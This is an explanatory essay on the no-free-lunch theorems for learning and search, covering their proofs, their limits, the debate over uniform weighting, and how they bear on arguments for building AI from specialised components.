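# Why no single machine learning algorithm is best: the no-free-lunch theorems and the case for systems built from specialised components

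## What does it mean for one learning algorithm to be better than another?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that read medical scans all use it. There are many procedures for deriving the rule, and in the 1990s researchers proved that none does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. These results are called the no-free-lunch theorems. Engineers and theorists have since drawn practical conclusions from them, among them that AI systems should consist of many specialised parts. Whether such a conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "better" means.

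### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, each example is an input paired with its correct answer, called its label. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Before eating, one can check whether a bowl is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. These three features give eight possible kinds of bowl. The label is "tasty" or "not tasty", and the task is to predict it from the features.

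Suppose someone has tried six of the eight kinds. The four cold bowls were bad, and the two hot, dull ones were good. These six labelled bowls are the training data. The two hot, bright bowls, one reeking and one not, are the unseen cases. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes training data and returns a model, which is a rule for predicting new cases. A model's error rate is the share of its predictions that are wrong. Its off-training-set error is its error rate on inputs that did not appear in the training data, here the two hot, bright bowls.

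One learning algorithm considers only rules that use at most one feature. There are eight such rules ("always tasty", "never tasty", and two for each feature), and only "tasty exactly when hot" agrees with all six training bowls. A second algorithm considers all 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of bowl. Four of these agree with the training data, and the algorithm returns the one with the fewest tasty bowls, which is "tasty exactly when hot and dull". Both models are perfect on the training data, but they disagree about both of the unseen bowls.

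The data cannot settle the disagreement, which comes from the algorithms' different inductive biases. An algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the training data equally well. The set of rules from which an algorithm chooses is its hypothesis class. The first algorithm's bias lies in its hypothesis class, which is too narrow to include the rival rule. The second has the widest class possible, and its bias lies in how it breaks ties. Riddle's (1999) lecture notes on learning from examples define inductive bias more strictly, as a minimal set of assumptions that, added to the training data, would let one deduce the algorithm's predictions. For the first algorithm, it is enough to assume that taste depends on at most one feature.

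(The vocabulary varies between authors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, for instance, use "model" for the hypothesis class, a common usage in statistics and an easy one to confuse with the trained predictor.)

### Better on which problems?

Four possibilities remain for the unseen bowls. The table gives the two models' off-training-set error in each case, with a coin toss for comparison.

| Truth about the two hot, bright bowls | "Tasty when hot" | "Tasty when hot and dull" | Coin toss (expected) |
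|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the reeking one tasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the other one tasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither tasty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first algorithm is better in the first row, and the second is better in the last. Comparing them over all four rows requires deciding how much each row counts. With equal weights, every column averages 0.5, so neither algorithm is better than the other or than the coin. But suppose the colour of the oats comes mostly from the light in the kitchen and has little to do with taste. Then the first row deserves more weight. If the rows have weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the first algorithm has an expected error of 0.3 and the second 0.7. A claim that one algorithm is better than another always depends on a set of problems and how they are weighted, even when the person making it mentions neither.

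That was an average-case comparison. A worst-case comparison drops the weights and uses only each algorithm's worst problem. Both algorithms then score 1 and the coin scores 0.5, so the coin ranks first even though it doesn't use the data. The two kinds of comparison can therefore rank the same methods differently, and a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

Two different results are called "no free lunch". *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post written for practitioners, distinguishes them. One is an average-case theorem, in which all algorithms tie. The other, from a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is that for every learning algorithm there is some task on which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. This second result doesn't require weighting the problems, but it is much weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm that succeeds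 may simply output the right answer to that one task without looking at the data. It therefore doesn't rule out one practical algorithm always beating another.

Worst-case performance can be a poor guide to usefulness in optimisation, where the aim is to find the best item in a large set of candidates. David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher quoted in the LessWrong forum post *What are the no free lunch theorems*, points out that brute-force search is already worst-case optimal, yet it is impractical. However, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, found that their theorems still allow "head-to-head" worst-case differences between search algorithms. Two algorithms can perform equally well on average even though one sometimes beats the other by more than it ever loses.

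A comparison also depends on how errors are counted. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) counts errors only on unseen inputs, whereas most of learning theory counts them on all inputs, including those seen in training. If all eight kinds of bowl turn up equally often, a model that is wrong only about the two hot, bright kinds has an off-training-set error of 1 but an overall error of 0.25. The no-free-lunch results hold when each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that they can fail under other scoring rules.

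### From Hume to Wolpert

David Hume raised this problem in 1739–40. He argued that however often we have seen two things go together, we have, as the website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes him, "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald set out his argument, neither pure logic nor experience can show that past patterns will continue. There is no contradiction in supposing that they stop, and arguing that inferences from experience will succeed because they have succeeded before is another inference of the same kind.

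In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell carried the point over to machines. He defined bias, in the wording that Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances", and he argued that a program without bias cannot generalise. The oatmeal shows why. An algorithm with no bias has to keep all four labellings that agree with the data. Two of the four make the reeking hot, bright bowl tasty and two do not, and the same holds for the other bowl. Every question about an unseen case ends in a tied vote, and it must, since for each labelling that fits the data there is another that differs from it only on the case in question. On this argument bias is what lets a program learn anything beyond the examples it has seen. (In everyday speech the word means a defect, which makes the older papers confusing to read.)

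Mitchell's argument leaves room for a best bias. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, seemed to rule this out by proving that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. Geoffrey Webb applied this result to Occam's razor, the preference for simple rules, in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance* (1996). He concluded that the razor can be a valuable bias only for some subset of all possible learning tasks, but added that real-world tasks might be such a subset. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's proof but objected that the law adds up performance over every conceivable target without regard to how probable each one is. They argued that such a sum is relevant only in a uniformly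 random universe. In the oatmeal example, this amounts to asking why the four rows should count equally. The dispute over what the theorems mean has mostly been about that question ever since.

David Wolpert published an early version of the results in 1992, and his 1996 paper became the standard reference. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms there are as many targets on which the first has the lower expected off-training-set error as targets on which the second does. His most provocative example concerns cross-validation, in which practitioners hold back part of their training data, test several algorithms on that part and keep the one that performs best. By Wolpert's count, there are as many targets on which they would do better with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst performer, as targets on which they would do better with cross-validation. A companion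 paper, which is cited much less, dealt with the senses in which algorithms do differ. Wolpert's 1997 paper with Macready extended the approach to optimisation. He credits the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

### Ensembles, routers, experts and modules

If no single algorithm is best everywhere, an engineer may want to use several. In an ensemble, several models each produce an output for the same input, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the outputs. In a routed system, a component called a router selects which model handles each input, so usually only one model produces an output. A mixture of experts applies a similar idea inside one neural network. A learned gate sends each input, or each token (a word or piece of a word), to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In most designs the gate and the experts are trained together, and nobody assigns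 an expert its subject in advance.

A modular system has components that do different jobs and exchange information only through defined interfaces. Ordinary software is modular. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the code around ChatGPT is too, and that only the neural network in the middle is a black box. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a reason for distinguishing modular systems from ensembles. In an ensemble, the other members' votes can override one member's error. In a chain where each step works on the previous step's output and no later step repairs an earlier error, the result is correct only if every step is, so the chain cannot be more reliable than its least reliable step.

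AI components are often not modular. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes modular parts as ones that can be connected or disconnected without changing, as with Lego bricks. When a company fine-tunes another developer's model by training it further on its own data, the two contributions blend, and an observer who has only the finished model cannot easily tell who contributed what.

### The argument for specialists

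People have used these ideas to build a four-step argument that now appears in research papers and on blogs. The first step is that no algorithm is best on every problem, and the second is that AI systems should therefore consist of specialists, each suited to its own task. The third is that such systems will be easier to audit, because an inspector can examine one part at a time. The fourth is that when one part fails, the rest will keep working. Few authors defend all four steps, and the later ones often rest on grounds unrelated to the theorems.

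*No single model will save us*, a blog post from 2026, comes close to the full argument. It starts from Wolpert and Macready's theorems and ends with a stable infrastructure of "pluggable" specialised models, which engineers can swap when something better arrives. It adds that they can test and validate a small model built for one domain in ways that a general model does not allow. The first step changes the subject, because Wolpert and Macready compared optimisation algorithms, which search a set of candidates for the best one, while the post is about trained models. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* criticises a similar misuse of Wolpert's separate theorem on supervised learning, which practitioners cite to claim that one model can't be the best at everything, although he did not prove that.

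In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, give the scholarly version of the first two steps. They cite the theorem against any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every task. They then restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system with a finite supply does better to use it on a finite set of tasks than to spread it over infinitely many. This claim differs from Wolpert's and needs its own defence, because his theorems do not involve energy. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Their one large concession is that a single system might match the protein specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, for instance by routing. For science and medicine, they recommend building the strongest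 available specialists and combining them where necessary.

Other papers also support the claim that narrow systems are easier to audit. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field should move beyond narrow systems, but accepts that a narrow system is "auditable, and certifiable" on inputs that resemble its training data, and that engineers can test it in isolation and replace it without redesigning the systems around it. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) says that when a single set of parameters carries out every function, engineers have to recheck the whole system after a small change. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Mini-Enedina, a small language model designed to analyse beams under load and to be incompetent at everything else.

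*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialisation on grounds of auditability and security. It defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, regardless of its internal structure. A single service assembled from fifty specialists would therefore count as general, so the paper's case against general systems does not automatically favour the composite systems that the popular argument recommends.

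*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) contrasts brittle, opaque single systems with the division of labour in the brain's cortex, and proposes "isolation of function" as a remedy. The evidence it cites is mostly about learning rather than breakdown, showing that a modular network can learn a new task without overwriting its old ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss an actual failure, the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. They argue that because Microsoft's cloud services are so closely connected, a break-in at one can endanger customers who use only some of the others. Those services were already separate products with separate jobs, and the danger came from the connections between them.

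## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

Wolpert's theorem on supervised learning, the textbook theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and Wolpert and Macready's theorem on search differ in their assumptions and conclusions, but their proofs all use the same counting argument, which needs only school algebra.

### Counting the labellings that fit the data

Suppose there are n possible inputs, and each has one correct label out of k possible labels. A labelling assigns a label to every input, so there are kⁿ labellings. The training data give the labels of m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs can still have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data.

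Fixing the label of any one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs open, so for each of the k labels, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the remaining labellings give the input that label. Whatever label a model predicts for the input is therefore right in one out of every k remaining labellings. Since this holds for every unseen input, every model has an off-training-set error of 1 − 1/k when averaged over the labellings that fit the data, which is 1/2 for two labels and 9/10 for ten. The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm arrived at its predictions, so the result covers all algorithms.

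The algorithms have the same distribution of errors, as well as the same average. A labelling on which a model makes exactly j mistakes is determined by which j of the n − m unseen inputs the model gets wrong, and which of the k − 1 labels it did not predict is the correct one for each. There are C(n − m, j) × (k − 1)ʲ such labellings, where C(n − m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n − m. This number is the same for every model, so no algorithm is safer than another: each has the same number of perfect scores, near misses and total failures.

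For the bowls of oatmeal, n is 8, k is 2 and m is 6, so four labellings remain. By the formula, an algorithm makes no mistakes on one of them, one mistake on two and two mistakes on one, which gives errors of 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, this is true of every possible algorithm, not just the two compared earlier.

The tie doesn't depend on how the six tastings turned out. They have 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes, and each leaves four labellings over which every algorithm averages 1/2. The 64 groups of four make up all 256 labellings, so every algorithm also averages 1/2 over the full set.

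Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version without features, in which someone predicts each morning whether the day's oats will be tasty, knowing only whether they were tasty on previous mornings. There are eight possible histories over three mornings. An algorithm specifies a prediction for each of seven situations (one with no past mornings, two with one and four with two), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one. This is true both of the algorithm that predicts the past will continue and of the one that always predicts it will reverse.

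### When labels are noisy

The theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer allows for bowls that look, feel and smell alike but taste different. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, inputs come from a finite or countable set and can follow any probability distribution. Each input x has its own probability p(x) of being tasty. The algorithm receives a number of independent examples and returns a model. Its off-training-set error is the probability that the model mislabels a new example whose input was not in the training data. If we average over all ways of setting the probabilities p(x), with each distributed independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected off-training-set error of every learning algorithm is exactly 1/2.

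The proof resembles the counting argument. Because the probabilities are independent, the training data contain no information about p(x) for an unseen x. A model that predicts "tasty" for x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). For each value that p(x) might take, 1 − p(x) is just as likely, so the model's probability of error averages 1/2.

The restriction to unseen inputs is essential because, even under the uniform average, algorithms differ in their error rates on inputs that were in the training data. Suppose someone has tried one bowl of kind x and found it tasty. If p(x) was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 beforehand, the chance that the next bowl of that kind is tasty is now 2/3. An algorithm that repeats the label from the training data will be wrong a third of the time, and one that predicts the opposite will be wrong two thirds of the time.

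The theorem also assumes that an algorithm is a fixed mapping from training data to models, with no other source of information, and that each prediction is either right or wrong. The proof's validity does not depend on whether the uniform average is reasonable. The algorithms still tie under some unequal weightings, provided these keep a certain symmetry between labels, but not under all of them.

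This result seems to conflict with learning theory, which has proofs that some algorithms work. The most common algorithm in that theory is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in its hypothesis class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, with N rules in the class and m independent examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / (2m)). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.019. The bound holds for any distribution of labelled inputs. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that picks the rule with the most mistakes has an expected error within 0.019 of the worst rule's. Yet under the no-free-lunch theorem, both algorithms have an average error of 1/2.

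Wolpert leaves out errors on inputs already seen, but this often makes too little difference to explain the conflict. If an input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely, and there are a million examples, the expected error rates with and without the seen inputs differ by at most about one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict differently. Empirical risk minimisation does find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class, but when almost all inputs are unseen and labels are as random as the uniform average makes them, the best and the worst rule both have an error close to 1/2.

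Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects to the guarantees on different grounds. The guarantees take the truth as fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a practitioner has one training set and does not know the truth. Using such a guarantee to advise the practitioner requires an assumption about which truths are probable, however many unseen inputs there are. Wolpert calls doing so without that assumption "simply wrong". Both sides still agree that the guarantees hold and that they yield no advantage under the uniform average.

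### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem also concerns two labels, but it does not average over problems. Suppose the number of training examples is at most half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of labelled inputs on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while another algorithm has an error of 0 on it.

To prove it, take m examples and a set of 2m equally likely inputs. The examples cover at most half of these inputs. By the counting argument, an algorithm's error on the remaining inputs is 1/2 when averaged over all labellings. Since these make up at least half of the set, its average error over the whole set is at least 1/4, even if it makes no mistakes on the inputs it has seen. At least one labelling must be at least as bad for the algorithm as the average, and this labelling is the problem described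 in the theorem. The other algorithm always outputs that labelling.

In the oats example, suppose someone tastes four bowls, each drawn at random from the eight kinds. The chance of missing any particular kind is (7/8)⁴, or about 0.59, and half of that is about 0.29. So for any algorithm, there is some way for the eight kinds to taste that gives it an expected error of at least 29% after four bowls.

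One can restate the bound as a probability of failure. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so if the expected error is at least 1/4, the error must be at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. (If the probability were any lower, the average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which equals 1/4.)

The proof is short but involves several nested averages. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the textbook's version for the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of proofs that the proof assistant software Isabelle has checked step by step.

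The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and the conclusion holds however improbable that labelling is. The theorem needs a limit on the amount of data because it counts errors on all inputs, and an algorithm that memorises its examples will eventually have seen nearly every input. Wolpert's theorem requires only that at least one input remain unseen.

Under Wolpert's average, unseen labels are random, so no algorithm can predict them better than chance. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, the problem that an algorithm fails on is learnable, because another algorithm gets it entirely right.

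Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related results by the philosopher Gordon Belot (2021), which also don't average over problems. Belot studied computable methods for predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones. For every method, there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further cases too, so some methods are strictly better than others but none is best. Belot also found that every method has an "evil twin" that does well only where the first does not.

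### Searching for the best candidate

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem concerns a search through a finite set of candidates, such as delivery routes, and involves no labels or training data. An objective function gives each candidate a score, such as the route's length. The search algorithm evaluates one candidate at a time, without repeats, and chooses the next using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores. Its performance can be measured by any number that depends only on the sequence of scores it has obtained, such as the shortest length so far.

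Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that any two search algorithms reach exactly a given level of performance on the same number of objective functions. This holds for any level, any number of evaluations and any performance measure. If all objective functions have equal weight, the two algorithms therefore have the same average performance.

The proof is again a counting argument. Suppose there are n candidates and v possible scores, and consider a particular sequence of m scores. The algorithm bases each choice on the scores it has received, so this sequence determines which m candidates it evaluated and what each one scored. The other n − m candidates can have any scores, so vⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce this sequence. That number is the same for every sequence of m scores and every algorithm. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics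 Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, recounts a more intuitive version by Joseph Culberson. Choosing an objective function at random from all possible ones is equivalent to rolling dice for each score when the algorithm evaluates a candidate, so no order of evaluation gives better scores on average.

Wolpert compares two algorithms that search for a low score, one by moving towards lower scores and the other by moving towards higher ones. Over all objective functions, the total margin by which the first wins equals the total margin by which it loses, even though the second seems to search in the wrong direction. Under these conditions, Igel and Toussaint report, every algorithm needs (n + 1)/(s + 1) evaluations on average to find an optimal candidate when s of the n candidates are optimal. With a million candidates and a single best one, that is slightly more than half a million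 evaluations.

Wolpert notes that the ban on revisiting candidates plays the same role as the restriction to unseen inputs in supervised learning. Without the ban, the algorithms would not all perform equally on average, because one that keeps returning to candidates it has already tried learns nothing from those evaluations and can do worse on average than random search. McDermott considers this a minor exception, because a programmer can make any repeating algorithm non-repeating by storing the scores it has already obtained.

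More importantly, the theorem applies only to one fixed set of candidates. McDermott criticises researchers who expect an algorithm to do badly in some other field because it does well at planning routes. The other field usually has a different set of candidates, in which case the theorem has no bearing on how the algorithm will do there. The theorem also doesn't imply that an algorithm that does well on small problems will do badly on large ones.

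### Which sets of problems produce a tie?

Nobody needs an algorithm to work on every conceivable objective function, so it matters whether the tie persists on smaller sets. In what is called the sharpened theorem, Schumacher and colleagues proved that all search algorithms tie on a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if taking any function in it and shuffling that function's scores among the candidates always produces a function that is also in the set.

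Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, A, B or C. The three corresponding functions form a closed set, because shuffling the scores only moves the prize to another door. Every order of opening the doors finds the prize after two doors on average, which matches the formula (3 + 1)/(1 + 1). Now suppose the prize is never behind C but is equally likely to be behind A or B, so the set is no longer closed. The order A, B, C then takes 1.5 doors on average, and the order C, B, A takes 2.5.

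The "if" half of the theorem follows from letting an algorithm run until it has evaluated every candidate. Two different functions can't give the same algorithm the same complete sequence of scores, because that sequence determines every candidate's score. Over all the shuffles of one function, every algorithm therefore produces each possible ordering of the scores exactly once, so all algorithms tie.

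Igel and Toussaint prove the "only if" half with two specially designed algorithms. Suppose that a function f is in the set and one of its shuffles, g, is not. Each algorithm evaluates the candidates in its own fixed order, and the second's order is chosen so that it obtains from g exactly the scores that the first obtains from f. An algorithm earns one point for producing that exact sequence of scores and nothing for any other. The first earns its point on f, but the second could earn one only on g, which is not in the set, so their averages over the set differ.

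The same proof works when functions have unequal probabilities. If f has probability 0.2 and g has probability 0.1, the first algorithm averages 0.2 points and the second 0.1. Igel and Toussaint conclude that all search algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally probable. Functions that are not shuffles of each other can have very different probabilities without breaking the tie. The objection that some problems are more common than others therefore succeeds only if the probabilities differ within a group of shuffles. Wolpert adds that algorithms also tie when their performance is averaged over all possible probability distributions, and a similar result holds for systems that learn how to learn.

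These statements have to cover all search algorithms, because two particular algorithms can tie even on a set that isn't closed. If the prize is equally likely to be behind A or C, opening the doors in the order A, B, C or C, B, A takes two doors on average, while B, A, C takes 2.5. McDermott describes a "focused" theorem by Whitley and Rowe, who construct small sets of functions on which a chosen group of algorithms must tie. He knows of no such set that anyone has shown to consist of problems of practical interest.

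Few sets of functions are closed. With three candidates, each scored 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Two of these are shuffles of each other when they contain the same number of 1s, so the eight fall into four groups: one function with no 1s, three with one, three with two, and one with three. A closed set must include all or none of each group, so only 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. This share falls very fast as candidates are added.

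| Candidates (two possible scores) | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | 255 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 63 | 4,294,967,295 | 0.0000015% |

Igel and Toussaint take the small share of closed sets as a first indication that the conditions for a tie rarely hold in practice. McDermott is unconvinced, and cites a reply by Whitley and Watson that every particular set of problems is rare, including the set an engineer cares about. Real problems are not drawn at random from all possible sets, so the share of closed sets is weak evidence about them.

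Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument, based on structure. In most real searches some candidates are neighbours, such as two routes that differ by one detour, and neighbours tend to have similar scores. Suppose that, for every function in a set, the scores of neighbours always differ by less than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Some shuffle will put the highest score next to the lowest and so produce a function outside the set, which means the set is not closed under shuffling. A limit on the number of local minima (candidates that score lower than all their neighbours) also prevents closure if it is below the largest number that a shuffle could produce.

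In the travelling-salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Woodward and Neil argued that the theorem holds for this problem because relabelling the cities turns one instance into another. McDermott points out that relabelling shuffles the cities, whereas the theorem requires shuffling the lengths of the routes. After that kind of shuffle, there may be no map on which the routes have their new lengths.

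If a set is not closed, at least one search algorithm does better on it than another, according to some performance measure. The theorem doesn't identify the better algorithm or guarantee that the difference is large. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

### A test with four candidates

Four candidates and two possible scores give only 16 functions, few enough to check every case. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) compared the 24 possible fixed orders for evaluating four candidates and counted how many evaluations each order needed to find a score of 0. The orders differed on individual functions, but each needed exactly 30 evaluations in total across all 16. The formula for the average search time gives the same total if one counts four evaluations for the function with no 0, as Sroka did.

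Sroka nonetheless reports "local violations" of the theorem. He built two new sets of test functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, and found that efficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.33 lower on each new set than on the originals. The statistical test behind this finding compares average scores across the three sets of functions, but it does not compare the 24 search orders, which is what the theorem is about.

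One of the reported effects seems to come from how the evaluations were counted. According to Sroka, one search order finds the optimum of a certain sum of two functions in three evaluations, but needs four for the function "alone". The sum and the function have the same value at every candidate, so the order must need the same number of evaluations for both, which is four according to the paper's table. The figure of three comes from adding the one evaluation needed for the first component to the two needed for the second.

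Sroka also tried larger problems, with four evaluations per search, and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between search orders. These tests used 50 functions for problems of size 10 and 30, 15 functions at size 50 and three at size 100. Gaps on so few functions are compatible with the theorem, which predicts a tie only over a closed set of functions with suitable weights. Only the complete test with four candidates checks the theorem, and its results matched the prediction exactly.

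### Where the theorems do not apply

Some exceptions depend on how one measures success. Suppose the two labels are 0 and 1, a model can predict any number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. On an unseen input, where both labels are equally likely, predicting 1/2 always gives a penalty of 1/4. Predicting 0 or 1 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 1/2. Predicting 1/2 is therefore better, even under the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that if the penalty is the absolute difference instead, a prediction of p has a penalty of p or 1 − p, so all predictions tie with an average of 1/2. Wolpert accepts that free lunches exist in supervised learning for penalties that don't meet his conditions.

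In search, the theorem covers any measure that depends only on an algorithm's own sequence of scores, but it can fail for measures that compare one algorithm's results with another's. McDermott explains this for problems with several objectives, such as making a part both strong and light, where researchers often compare algorithms this way. Every algorithm still produces every sequence of scores on some function, but two algorithms may produce a pair of sequences on the same function that no other two algorithms ever produce together, and a comparative measure can reward that pair.

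Coevolution is another exception. In a coevolutionary search, a candidate's score depends on contests with other candidates, as when chess programs improve by playing each other, and the algorithm also chooses the opponents. Wolpert and Macready themselves published free-lunch results for this setting in 2005. McDermott compares this exception to the one for revisited candidates, because an algorithm that tests its champion only against weak opponents wastes evaluations and can do worse than random search.

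Researchers disagree about whether the theorem holds for continuous problems, in which the candidates form a continuum, such as all possible angles of a wing. Auger and Teytaud claimed that it fails. Rowe and colleagues replied that this conclusion came from stating the theorem in terms of probability, which is hard to extend to a continuum, and that a similar result holds if the theorem is stated in terms of symmetry. McDermott declines to take sides, partly because computers work with a finite number of values anyway. van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, treat the question as settled in favour of Auger and Teytaud, and do not mention the reply. But they think it matters little in practice, because the class of continuous functions is so broad that knowing a problem belongs to it hardly helps in choosing an algorithm.

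## Why do a few general methods work well on so many real problems?

Twenty years ago, a program that found people in photographs had almost nothing in common with one that sorted documents by topic. Neural networks later replaced both, and a single design, the transformer, now handles images, text and tables of numbers. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) present this history as a puzzle for anyone who takes the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to tailor algorithms to problems. If all algorithms perform equally well on average, either that average is the wrong one to take, or real problems share some property that it leaves out.

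### The dispute over equal weights

Giving every labelling equal weight has strong consequences, even though it looks neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who applied the same weighting to endless sequences of zeros and ones. Under this weighting, the probability is 1 that zeros and ones are equally common in the long run and that no computer program can generate the sequence. Schurz concludes that people who adopt it are "strongly biased", since they are certain in advance that the world is irregular. This supports the objection by Rao and colleagues that the average is relevant only in a random universe.

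Wolpert replies that he never put the uniform distribution forward as a description of the world. He uses it as a tool for finding out what performance depends on, and his answer is an inner-product formula. With finitely many possibilities, it reads:

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × M(f, h)

Here d is the training data, c is a particular off-training-set error, and the sum runs over every pair of a model h and a possible truth f. P(h | d), the probability that the algorithm returns h when given d, depends only on the algorithm. P(f | d), the probability that f is the truth given d, depends only on the world. In the simplest case, M(f, h) is 1 if h has error c when f is true, and 0 otherwise. So an algorithm does well if the models it tends to return are close to the probable truths. Wolpert describes this match as how "aligned" the algorithm is with the world.

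In the oatmeal example, the model "tasty when hot" had an expected error of 0.3 with the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on the four remaining labellings. If we swap the first and last weights, its expected error rises to 0.7 because the same inductive bias now suits the problem badly.

Wolpert accepts that some algorithms do better than others in practice because the possible labellings have unequal weights. But he doesn't think a practitioner can defend a favourite algorithm merely by saying that the real weights are unequal, because they might favour a rival. He also points out that algorithms tie when averaged over all possible weightings, because each labelling has the same average weight across them.

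Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider this inconclusive, because treating all weightings alike is again an assumption of uniformity, now about weightings instead of problems. They also question what the weights mean. If they are degrees of belief, equal weights need a defence too, and philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance requires them. If they are physical chances, which seems to be what Wolpert has in mind, someone has to explain in what sense the universe draws learning problems from a distribution. They think Wolpert's critics made a tactical mistake in trying to show that the world's distribution is not uniform, because whoever claims that all algorithms are equivalent should have to justify the weights behind that claim.

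This objection succeeds against the claim in Wolpert's 1996 paper that there are no a priori distinctions between algorithms, because that claim depends on the equal weights. It doesn't affect his weaker 1992 statement that nobody can rule out a universe of this kind by a priori reasoning, which remains true.

### Why prefer cross-validation to its opposite?

Cross-validation is still the case where common sense is hardest to justify. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite algorithms. One chooses by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst performer. Hardly anyone would side with the second scientist. The preference for cross-validation is almost the only bias that researchers don't argue about; they dispute even the preference for smooth or simple rules. Yet Wolpert says it is very hard to write down the distribution of problems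 that would justify preferring cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the difficulty comes from how the theorems define an algorithm, as something that takes only data. Many standard algorithms also need a second input. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class, a Bayesian method needs a prior probability distribution, and cross-validation needs a list of candidate algorithms. Fixing the second input produces a data-only algorithm with a bias, and the theorems apply to it. Before that, the method has no particular bias that would suit one kind of world, so it makes little sense to ask which worlds it works in. One can still ask whether it makes good use of whatever second input it receives.

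Cross-validation can beat its opposite, anti-cross-validation, by much more than it can lose to it. In a simple version of cross-validation, each of m algorithms trains on the first half of n independent examples, and the method keeps the model with the fewest errors on the second half. Its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 0.021 for 100 candidates and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation keeps the model with the most errors, so by the same reasoning its expected error is within 0.021 of the worst candidate's. Cross-validation's expected error can therefore be at most about 0.043 higher than anti-cross-validation's, but it can be lower by nearly the whole gap between the best and worst candidates.

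This is compatible with an exact tie under the uniform average if small losses greatly outnumber large wins. In the example, cross-validation must lose on at least eleven labellings for every one on which it wins by 0.5. (This assumes that nearly all inputs are unseen, so counting errors on the seen ones would hardly matter.) Wolpert himself speculates that such lopsided comparisons might one day justify cross-validation.

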